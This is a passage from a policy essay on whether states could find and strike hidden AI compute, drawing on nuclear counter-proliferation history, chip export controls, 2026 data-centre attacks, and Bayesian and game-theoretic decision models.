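Intelligence on other weapons had similar gaps. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign*, a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that American agencies had not identified all of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. The CIA suspected 34 sites of links to chemical weapons. UN inspectors later carried out chemical inspections at more than 60 locations, though some of these may not have been part of the programme.

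Incomplete knowledge did make the bombing of Iraq's nuclear programme fail. Iraq lost the programme because it lost the war and had to let in inspectors, who found the equipment and destroyed it. The inspectors found enough to give advocates of verified agreements some encouragement, but Iraq let them in only after a military defeat that nobody expects to inflict on China.

### The search for Scud launchers

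Iraq fired 88 Scud ballistic missiles during the same war. According to the pseudonymous military blogger Secretary of Defense Rock, in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, allied intelligence had identified 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, and the coalition destroyed or neutralised them in the opening days. Iraq never tried to use them and instead fired from mobile launchers, which could hide before a launch and drive away afterwards.

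Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that a launcher could be five miles from its firing point within ten minutes, so a pilot might have to search 78 square miles. After another ten minutes at the same speed, the area would be four times as large.

Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, or about 28 for every missile Iraq fired. According to Time, American commanders announced during the war that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, but UN inspectors later found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the vehicles that pilots had taken for launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles. Iraq said it had lost no launchers to air attack. Its word is weak evidence, but the Pentagon conceded that the damage was less than it had thought.

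The search may still have helped, even though pilots destroyed almost nothing. The air force reported that its attacks dramatically reduced how often Iraq fired, presumably because crews who have to keep hiding can't launch as quickly, though Iraq may also have been saving missiles. The same pressure would slow a mobile training cluster only if its owner believed searchers might find it.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that mobile forces have since become much easier to find. They describe sensors that collect more kinds of signal, operate for longer, produce sharper images and send them to commanders faster. As an example, they model radar satellites and drones searching North Korea's roads for missile launchers.

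If they are right, the Scud hunt is a poor guide to what a major power could find today. But their case relies on modelling, and an opponent can respond with decoys, camouflage and jamming. Their case also applies best to vehicles on open roads. Better sensors might help an attacker follow chips in shipping containers, but they would be much less useful for finding a data centre inside a building that looks like a warehouse.

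### Syria, 2007

Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 is the best historical support for the view that an attacker can miss things and still succeed. Syria had built a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help and disguised the building so it didn't look like a reactor from the air. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating. Syria cleared the ruins, denied everything and did not retaliate.

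The attackers had incomplete knowledge of the programme. American officials said in 2008 that they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and Syria later refused to let inspectors visit three other sites they suspected were connected to the reactor. These gaps had little practical effect because the rest of the programme, including any extraction plant, depended on that one reactor, which Syria could not easily replace.

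Analysts still disagree about how close Syria had come to a weapon, partly because nobody found the extraction plant. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to know whether the government would have tried again.

In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive or fail to find a supplier. A state partway there might give up or rebuild. An attack may speed up the programme of a state that has mastered the technology, because it can rebuild faster and its officials have more at stake in doing so. Syria belongs near the beginning of this scale, while a country with its own chip designers, thousands of AI researchers and data centres in many provinces belongs near the end.

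Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed programmes came well before the threat was imminent, a stage at which international law gives an attacker the least support.

### Weapons that were not there

In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq to remove weapons that did not exist. American intelligence agencies had judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

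The agencies' earlier failure contributed to this one, because analysts who had missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites before 1991 were anxious not to be fooled again. UN inspectors also could not account for some of the chemical and biological material Iraq had once held, and many officials assumed it still existed. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no weapons, some officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding them well.

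Historians dispute how much political leaders exaggerated what the agencies told them, and whether Saddam would have restarted the programmes once sanctions ended. The basic error is the same however these disputes are settled, and it would be easy to repeat with chips. A government already convinced its rival was cheating might assume that the million or so H100-equivalents Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for were all in one secret data centre.

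### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan with cruise missiles from a submarine. The attackers knew a great deal about these places, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had visited for years.

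Estimates of the damage varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, the director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years, and in early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. These estimates partly measured different things, since a state can resume some enrichment long before it has rebuilt everything.

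It also remained unclear what had happened to the uranium. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade*. Shafaq News reports that the IAEA warned Iran's declared stocks would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

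Inspectors used to check this material regularly. They could say that none had gone missing because they had an unbroken record of measurements, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. By November 2025 they had not had access to the material for five months. In February 2026 the agency said it could not provide any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that it considered normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable.

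The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to prevent it from building a bomb. After three months of fighting, the IAEA's assessment had hardly changed. According to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, inspectors had still not returned to the sites the two countries had bombed in 2025. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, told the agency's board that Iran had not let inspectors in, although no technical obstacle kept them out. Later that year, The Jerusalem Post quoted IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi telling the board that the agency had lost track of the uranium more than a year earlier.

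Losing track of uranium doesn't show that anyone is using it. Some may be under rubble, and American and Israeli intelligence may know more than the IAEA does. Damage to the enrichment plants also makes the material harder to turn into weapons. But whatever delay the attackers gained, their strikes also helped end the inspections that had shown them how much uranium there was and where Iran kept it.

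An attack on a country that had joined an AI agreement could have the same effect. If its government expelled the inspectors, the register of its chips would start going out of date that day, and any surviving chips would become hidden compute, even those that had been in declared data centres.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of them. Analysts disagree about how much the controls have achieved despite the smuggling, partly because they measure success differently.

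McGuire argues that the controls are working in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after an American policy change in December 2025. He calculates that even if Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, their total computing power would have been only about 5 per cent of that of the chips Nvidia made that year. On similarly generous assumptions, he forecasts 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027.

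Controls on manufacturing equipment explain much of this. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, cannot get the tools to move beyond a process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Memory is another constraint. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce enough silicon for as many as 1.5 million AI chip dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the fast memory that Washington had restricted in December 2024. The United States didn't have to find any data centres to slow production in this way.

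Huawei also benefited from leaks in the export controls. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the controls, so some of the chips that appear to be made in China may contain dies made in Taiwan.

Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, argues that China needs only enough AI chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, so national totals are the wrong measure. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Even so, he thought China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000, the scale of the largest American training runs at the time, and could probably go on to match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. He expects the controls to matter most around 2030, if a single frontier model then takes millions of chips and a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic ones is no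 longer enough.

Harithas's count overstates China's strength because it treats weak and powerful chips alike. About 2.7 million of the Chinese total are chips that Nvidia modified to comply with the controls. About 1.9 million of those belong to a later group, mainly H20s. An H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200, and the whole group is equivalent to roughly 300,000 H200s. His point about concentration still holds. China's estimated total at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in little more than a week if they were all used together.

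The controls have probably reduced China's total AI compute a good deal. Before they took effect, China accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. By the end of 2025, it had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute, even including smuggled chips. With a fifth of the world total, it would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what it had. This comparison overstates the controls' effect, because American companies' spending on AI has grown so fast that China's share would probably have fallen anyway.

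The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which is consistent with a continuing shortage, though one site is weak evidence about the whole country. Epoch also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power. That could mean that China is replacing what it can no longer buy, or mainly that it can buy much less. C4ADS reported in September that restricted chips were still arriving, which shows that enforcement remains incomplete. Tencent's deal for 15,000 advanced chips in Japan shows that a company can obtain computing power without importing chips.

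US export policy may matter more than smuggling. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200 chip to China. McGuire calculated that exporting three million in a year would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until at least 2028 or 2029. That would be more than four times what Epoch estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. McGuire's figure is a scenario rather than a record of sales, but it suggests that one government decision can undo the results of years of enforcement.

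The controls thus seem to have constrained China's AI industry without preventing a frontier project there. This is good evidence that leaky sanctions can be useful, but much weaker evidence that sanctions alone could stop a single determined laboratory, especially one that already has its chips.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Amazon confirmed that Iran's drone strikes of 1 March 2026 caused structural damage to data centres and interrupted their power. Water from the fire-suppression systems then caused further damage. Brookings adds that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, without destroying the chips.

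The Asia Society Policy Institute reports that the outages affected business software as well as banks. A week later, an American-Israeli missile hit the digital security centre of Sepah Bank in Tehran, which the attackers linked to Iran's military. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that another strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April, and that debris from an interception slightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai.

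Amazon's damaged sites were still offline in September, so the attack succeeded in reducing capacity for more than half a year. Customers could move their work to Amazon's other sites, and the effect on banking apps might seem only a brief inconvenience.

A preventive attacker would care about computing capacity. Amazon's customers could move because Amazon had spare machines in other countries, and an ordinary banking application needs few machines. A developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 chips would need another of about that size, and few developers leave one idle. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) cites experts who said that even the Pentagon and other American security agencies had little spare computing capacity to replace what they lost in wartime. A rival could take chips from commercial users instead, but those users would lose their services.

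The strikes' effect on plans for future data centres is less clear. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran tried and failed to make investors hesitate about AI projects in the Emirates. AGSI says that the attacks changed the risks of investing there. Both could be true, since a company can keep building while paying more for insurance and air defence. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground sites, jamming and air defences as possible protection, but warns that they are costly and may not reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

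None of these attacks shows what an attacker can achieve against hidden compute, so the closest evidence on searching for a secret project still comes from nuclear programmes.

### How far chips resemble nuclear material

The nuclear cases are useful for thinking about compute only where chips behave like uranium or plutonium, and in some respects they don't.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
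| Ease of replacement | A state with enrichment plants can make more; others need a willing supplier | A few foreign factories make the best chips, though smugglers can carry them and some states can make weaker ones |
| Visibility | Stored uranium is very hard to detect from a distance | Large working clusters need conspicuous power and cooling; chips in storage are also hard to find, but do no computing |
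| Civilian use | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has very few civilian uses | Most chips serve civilian customers |
| What survives an attack | Material at missed sites, designs and scientists' knowledge | Chips at missed sites, researchers' knowledge and any copies of the model |

The most important difference between uranium and AI chips is probably the quantity needed. A tenth of Iran's missing stockpile of 60 per cent uranium, about 44 kilograms, could provide material for a bomb after further enrichment, and would fit in a car. Finding 90 per cent of such a stockpile is therefore not enough. A small remainder of undetected chips is less dangerous at present, because completing a training run on the scale of Grok 4 within a year takes about 40,000 H100-equivalents. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model, while the amount of uranium needed for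 a simple bomb stays much the same.

Chips also become less useful over time, whereas uranium like Iran's can sit in a tunnel for decades and remain just as useful, so a state can hide it and wait. Chips wear out in use, and even those in storage fall behind newer models. An attacker that has destroyed most of a rival's chips and cut off replacements can therefore expect the rest to lose value.

AI chips have civilian uses, which makes it harder for inspectors to know what to look for. An undeclared container of highly enriched uranium would be alarming wherever they found it, but a rack of undeclared H100s could belong to a hospital. Inspectors would also start with less precise figures. The IAEA could give Iran's uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, while the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. Brookings notes that H100s are small enough to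 smuggle but that some other AI chips, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, are much harder to steal. Inspectors would have an easier job if developers moved to larger, more tightly integrated machines.

A developer can restore a finished model from any surviving copy of its weights, provided it still has enough chips to run it. Nuclear programmes have no close equivalent. Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge after the attack on Osirak, but they could not restore the reactor this way.

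## How to decide when hidden compute cannot be ruled out

A government that suspects a rival of hiding compute can leave a dangerous project alone because it hasn't found it, or attack a project that doesn't exist. The United States made the first mistake with Iraq's weapons programs before 1991 and the second in 2003.

A government that attacks on weak evidence will miss fewer real projects but attack more sites that have none. Guarding against one of these mistakes usually makes the other more likely, though better intelligence can reduce both risks. Until the government has that intelligence, it has to decide which mistake would do more harm.

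### What a search or an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a suspicion were true with how likely it would be if the suspicion were false. The probabilities and losses in the examples below are invented.

Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden site. They run a search that would find such a site 80 per cent of the time, and it finds nothing. In 100 such cases, the rival would have a hidden site in 30, and the search would miss six of them. The search would also find nothing in the other 70, where there is no site. Six of the 76 empty searches would have missed a site, so the chance of a hidden site falls from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent.

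The 80 per cent has to be the chance of finding a disguised site, which Clymer's satellite test didn't measure. If the search would find a fifth of disguised sites, an empty result lowers the 30 per cent only to about 26. Repeating the search helps only if the method changes, because a disguise that hid a site from a satellite once will probably do so again.

Alarms are easy to misread too. Suppose the chance of a secret project is 5 per cent, and a warning system raises the alarm for 80 per cent of real projects and 10 per cent of innocent cases. In 1,000 cases, the 50 real projects would produce 40 alarms and the 950 innocent cases would produce 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 per cent, would be correct. An official who hears that the system catches 80 per cent of projects might easily assume that 80 per cent of its alarms are correct.

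A second alarm of the same quality would raise the chance to about 77 per cent if it were independent of the first. Alarms from two agencies that rely on the same informant are not independent.

The probability an official assigns to a secret AI project before any alarm matters a great deal, and there is hardly any record from which to estimate it. After one alarm, an official who began at 1 per cent should raise that to 7 per cent, while one who began at 20 per cent should raise it to 67 per cent. They could agree completely about the quality of the intelligence and still disagree about whether to attack.

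### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule connects these probabilities to a decision. A government should act only if

(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*V* > *K*

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of the feared outcome if the government does nothing, and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance if it acts. *V* is the harm the outcome would do, and *K* is the harm done by acting, including deaths, retaliation and the loss of any inspections.

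If the outcome would do five times as much harm as acting to prevent it, the action has to reduce the chance of that outcome by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent without action and 40 per cent with it, because some sites were missed. The expected harm prevented is then only half the harm from acting, so the action fails the test. If the action instead brings the chance down to 15 per cent, it prevents 1.75 times as much expected harm as it causes, so it passes.

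Missed sites affect the result through *p*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose the rival would have a 50 per cent chance of success if enough of its compute survived, and a 5 per cent chance if too little did. The attack then passes as long as the chance of leaving enough is below about 56 per cent, so it can be worth making even when it is slightly more likely than not to leave a viable project. But if the rival redoubled its efforts, as Iraq did after Osirak, and raised the 50 per cent chance to 70, the limit would fall to about 38 per cent.

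These figures assume that the project exists. If a single alarm has left the government only 30 per cent sure of that, an attack that would cut a real project's chance of success from 50 to 15 per cent reduces the overall risk by only 10.5 points. That is about half the reduction needed to justify an attack, so the government shouldn't attack. It would have to be at least 57 per cent sure that the project was real, and two independent alarms would make it that sure.

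An action that passes the test may still not be the best choice, because the rule compares it only with doing nothing. The successful attack above had a net benefit of 0.75*K*. If pressing for inspections cost 0.2*K* and reduced the chance of the feared outcome from 50 to 25 per cent, its net benefit would be 1.05*K*. The attack would reduce the danger more, but inspections would be the better choice because they cost much less.

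Another option is limited containment. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one shares its aims. Containment short of war gives a hostile rising state less to gain from feigning cooperation, so real cooperation becomes more believable. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows their goals are incompatible.

Some people fear that superintelligence could end human civilisation. Even with stakes that high, a slight suspicion doesn't necessarily justify attacking a nuclear power, because the attack could also end in catastrophe and *K* has to include that. If *V* is a thousand times *K*, reducing the risk by just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough to pass the test. But if nuclear war would be about as bad as the feared AI outcome, the attack must reduce the chance of that outcome by more than it raises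 the chance of nuclear war.

### Attacking without proof

The decision rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a rival will consider how likely it is to be caught. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If its adversary is certain to see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is no war. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to make it and present its new power as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of an investment.

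An earlier version of the model gave the rising state only one chance to acquire the weapon. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, explain that this version could lead both sides to act unpredictably, with the rising state sometimes arming and its opponent sometimes attacking. Neither could safely settle on a fixed policy, because a rising state that never armed would give its opponent no reason to attack, and without the threat of attack it would have a strong reason to arm.

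More effective weapons can make mistaken attacks more common. In the earlier example, the government had to be 57 per cent sure that the project existed before attacking. If the downside of attacking halved, it would need to be only 29 per cent sure. A government that attacked at that threshold would be wrong about the project's existence 71 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent. The rule might justify each attack in advance, even though most would turn out to be mistakes.

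The model fits AI less well than it fits weapons programmes. Debs and Monteiro assume that a state that sees its rival's investment knows what the rival is doing. AI data centres are dual-use, so even perfect knowledge of a rival's hardware might not be enough to produce the peace the model predicts.

### Watching and waiting

Bas and Coe are more concerned with how far a project has advanced than with whether it exists. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, one state has a new weapon and its rival has a chance *λ* of acquiring it in each period. Let *w* be the first state's chance of winning a war now, and *w*′ its chance once the rival also has the weapon. War costs the two sides *a* and *b* in every later period, measured as shares of what they are disputing. The number *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much they value the next period compared with this one. After rearrangement, Bas and Coe's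 condition for war is

*λ*(*w* − *w*′ − *a* − *b*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 1 − *w* + *a*

The left side is what the state would lose by letting the rival catch up. The right side is what it would give up by fighting now if the rival offered it everything in dispute to keep the peace. If *w* is 0.8, *w*′ is 0.5, each side's cost is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9, the state attacks only when the rival's chance of success exceeds one in three per period.

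That chance usually grows as a programme advances, so the state has reason to wait and put off the losses of a war. But the rival may get lucky and finish early. Bas and Coe think the reason to wait partly explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did. It tested one in 1949. Other historians put more weight on American unreadiness for war or on moral objections.

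Their model also explains why a rival that has admitted to having a project would still hide its progress. The watching state would attack just before the project succeeded if it could see every step, but if it sees nothing, it never knows that success is imminent and may never feel an urgent need to attack.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War (2016)* divides a nuclear programme into an early stage and an advanced one. A state watching a rival's programme occasionally learns which stage it has reached. If the state learns that the programme is advanced, it attacks at once. If it learns that the programme is still at the early stage, it is reassured for a while. If it hears nothing for long enough, it may attack anyway.

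The table applies Bas and Coe's formula to two invented programmes. In one, the rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of passing the early stage and a 20 per cent chance of finishing the advanced stage once it gets there. In the other, these chances are reversed.

| Years without news | Chance the programme is advanced, if the advanced stage is quicker | Chance the programme is advanced, if the advanced stage is slower |
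|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 3 | 19% | 43% |
| 5 | 26% | 59% |
| 10 | 36% | 80% |
| Indefinitely | Approaches 44% | Approaches 100% |

In Bas and Coe's model, a watcher who hears nothing grows more suspicious. News is equally likely at either stage of the programme, so hearing nothing doesn't reassure the watcher, while the programme has more time to advance. In the earlier example, an empty search made the government less suspicious because a real site would probably have shown up.

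Suspicion levels off in the middle column because the model assumes that everyone learns immediately when the rival gets the bomb. If the rival had been close for years, it should have succeeded by now, and everyone would know. Immediate discovery is a doubtful assumption for AI, since a government could finish a model and use it in secret. Without that assumption, the chance that the first programme had at least passed the early stage would be 65 per cent after ten years and would keep rising.

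Bas and Coe call a war "mistaken" if a state attacks a rival's nuclear programme while it is still at the early stage. Better monitoring generally makes these wars less likely, because the state can wait for more information. But if monitoring is poor and the state is impatient, improving monitoring can also make a nuclear bomb more likely, because a report that the programme is still at the early stage may delay an attack long enough for the rival to finish.

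Bas and Coe compared their predictions with the history of nuclear programmes and found that progress and intelligence estimates explained most of the outcomes. They tested one prediction on 22 episodes. They mostly had to use American estimates, even when the likely attacker was another country, so this support is useful but fairly rough.

The states in these models also know the odds of each step, but no government knows those odds for AI. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models in which states can foresee changes in power predict too much war. When states have to estimate those changes from past and present capabilities, war can still happen, but the uncertainty makes it less likely.

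A deal could be an alternative to both waiting and war, but it may be possible only at certain times. In a later study of nuclear negotiations, Bas and Coe conclude that states can make a deal only if damaging conflict would otherwise occur. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the other side believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to offer more, so a rival that expects one may refuse an early offer and continue its programme. With AI, the parties might not recognise the late stage in time to negotiate.

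### The incentive to act early

Poor detection lowers the benefit of an attack, because more of the rival's compute survives. But if a government expects detection to get worse, it may be tempted to attack before the rival disperses its chips.

Suppose the government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a project is real. As before, an attack on a real project would reduce the project's chance of success from 50 to 15 per cent, and success would do five times as much harm as the attack costs. The attack then barely passes the test, with a net benefit of 0.05*K*.

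Now suppose the government could learn for certain whether the project existed by waiting a year. If the hardware stayed where it was, the government would attack only in the 60 per cent of cases where the project was real, and the expected net benefit would rise to 0.45*K*. If the hardware were dispersed during that year, waiting would still be better even if a later attack could reduce the rival's chance only to 25 per cent. If a later attack would leave that chance at 30 per cent or more, it would not be worth making, and the government would do slightly better by attacking now.

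The example leaves out the chance that the project finishes during the year, which favours attacking sooner, and the chance that the rival accepts inspections, which favours waiting. It still shows that the loss of some targets justifies an immediate attack only if that loss outweighs the value of finding out whether there is anything to attack.

A government is most tempted to attack early when it can find 90 per cent of a rival's compute now but expects to find only 60 per cent later. One that can find 60 per cent now and expects to find the same share next year may have a weak case for attacking, and it has no special reason to hurry. A rival that fears an early attack will disperse its compute sooner, and signs of dispersal may convince its enemy that its chance to attack is shrinking. Mazarr's advice to hide and harden AI infrastructure could make a country safer once the work was complete,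 but more exposed to attack while it was under way.

### The race between concealment and detection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model how the balance between hiding and finding secret nuclear weapons programmes might change over ten years. They treat AI as a tool that could help a state design and conceal a bomb, or help others detect the work. They do not study hidden AI hardware.

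They initially score the rival's ability to evade detection at 20 and the world's ability to detect a secret programme at 50. Their Relative Advantage Index is the first score minus the second, so it starts at −30. Detection has the advantage while the index is negative.

Companies improve general-purpose AI and manufacturing tools for commercial reasons, but both also help states hide weapons work, so the evasion score rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. Governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, so the basic scenario adds five points to the detection score in the third year and four in the seventh. Even with the slowest growth in evasion, detection loses its lead after a little more than six years.

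Allison and Herzog also test a large, early investment in detection, with bigger improvements in the first, third and sixth years. The table shows how many secret nuclear weapons efforts they expect to escape detection within a decade. The last two columns allow for opportunists, meaning states that start a programme because hiding has become easy.

| Initial doubling time for evasion | Ordinary detection | Early investment | Ordinary detection, with opportunists | Early investment, with opportunists |
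|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| About 2 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Without opportunists, the model assumes an average of only half an attempt per decade, so 0.40 undetected attempts means that about four fifths escape notice. Early investment in detection makes a large difference when evasion improves slowly, but almost none when it improves very fast. With opportunists, the chance of at least one undetected attempt under ordinary detection is 76 per cent in the scenario where evasion improves fastest. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would gain more by restricting the enabling technologies, or reducing states' desire for the bomb, than by buying better detectors.

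They chose the starting scores and many of the other numbers for plausibility, and they present the index as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. Some of their results also need checking. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their own formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent.

The numbers can't be applied to compute, but the pattern may be similar. Better algorithms and distributed training gradually make a dangerous project easier to hide, while a new law on chip tracking could suddenly improve detection. A government that expected to lose its advantage in six years might want to attack in the fifth year. Upgrading detection earlier may be a less dangerous response. In Allison and Herzog's model, when evasion is improving fast, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than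 doubling its size.

### After a failed first attack

Bas and Coe assume in their models that a war settles the dispute. They mention that a limited attack might have to be repeated but leave this out for simplicity. Bombing some data centres would almost certainly be a limited attack, so a government should include the possible cost of later attacks in *K* before it launches the first.

The possibility of a second attack can change the decision. In the earlier example, an attack that cut the rival's chance of success from 50 to 15 per cent had a benefit of 1.75*K*. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the first attack falls short and the government feels bound to launch a second, which would cost three times as much because the rival is ready to retaliate. The expected cost then rises from *K* to 2.2*K*, which exceeds the benefit, so the plan fails the test even if the 15 per cent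 already includes whatever the second attack would achieve.

After a disappointing attack, a government should ignore what it has already lost and apply the rule again. If the first attack left the rival's chance at 40 per cent and a second would reduce it to 30 per cent, the benefit is still only half of the original *K*. The government will probably lose more than that by attacking again. Leaders may order the second attack anyway, because stopping would mean admitting that they had risked a war for very little. Stopping would be easier if they had decided beforehand what result would count as failure.

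The attackers may not know whether the first attack failed. The rival will tighten security, so a search that finds nothing becomes less reassuring. If the attackers initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a hidden site exists, an empty search lowers that to about 8 per cent when the search had an 80 per cent chance of finding the site, but only to about 20 per cent when it had a 40 per cent chance. The attackers could stop too early or keep bombing a project that no longer exists.

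### Who should bear the burden of proof

The prevailing view is that the law of armed conflict puts the burden of proof on the attacker. A government that fears a secret project might answer that its rival should have to prove it has no hidden chips, because only the rival knows where all its chips are.

Bas and Coe point out that a state will claim to be making slow progress whether or not it is true, so its adversary will ignore the claim. Comprehensive inspections can be more convincing, because a state whose programme is advancing slowly may offer them to avoid an attack, while one close to success has good reason to refuse or delay them.

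A state with no secret project may still refuse inspection, to protect commercial secrets or avoid giving its enemy a list of targets. Suppose 90 per cent of states with a secret project would refuse, but so would 60 per cent of those without one. If the estimated chance of a secret project was 5 per cent beforehand, a refusal would raise it to only about 7 per cent. If an agreement made inspections routine and only 10 per cent of innocent states refused, with the other figures unchanged, a refusal would raise it to about 32 per cent. Such an agreement can therefore justify shifting some of the burden of proof to the suspected state.

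States also need some assurance that openness will protect them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes in its introduction that many of the nuclear programmes attacked or considered for attack were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. If accepting inspections doesn't reduce the danger of attack, a government has less reason to accept them.

How much proof an accuser needs should depend on what it wants to do. In the examples, the accuser had to be at least 57 per cent confident that the project existed to justify the attack. A sanction that did a tenth as much harm, and reduced a real project's chance of success by ten percentage points, would require only 20 per cent confidence. A single alarm that left the accuser 30 per cent confident could therefore justify the sanction but not the attack.

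The accuser is also a poor judge of its own case, because some of the harm from an attack will fall on people in other countries. A government that counts only its own losses may set *K* too low and attack on evidence that wouldn't satisfy anyone else. Showing the evidence to other governments first would make this less likely, though it might expose a source or prompt the rival to move its chips.
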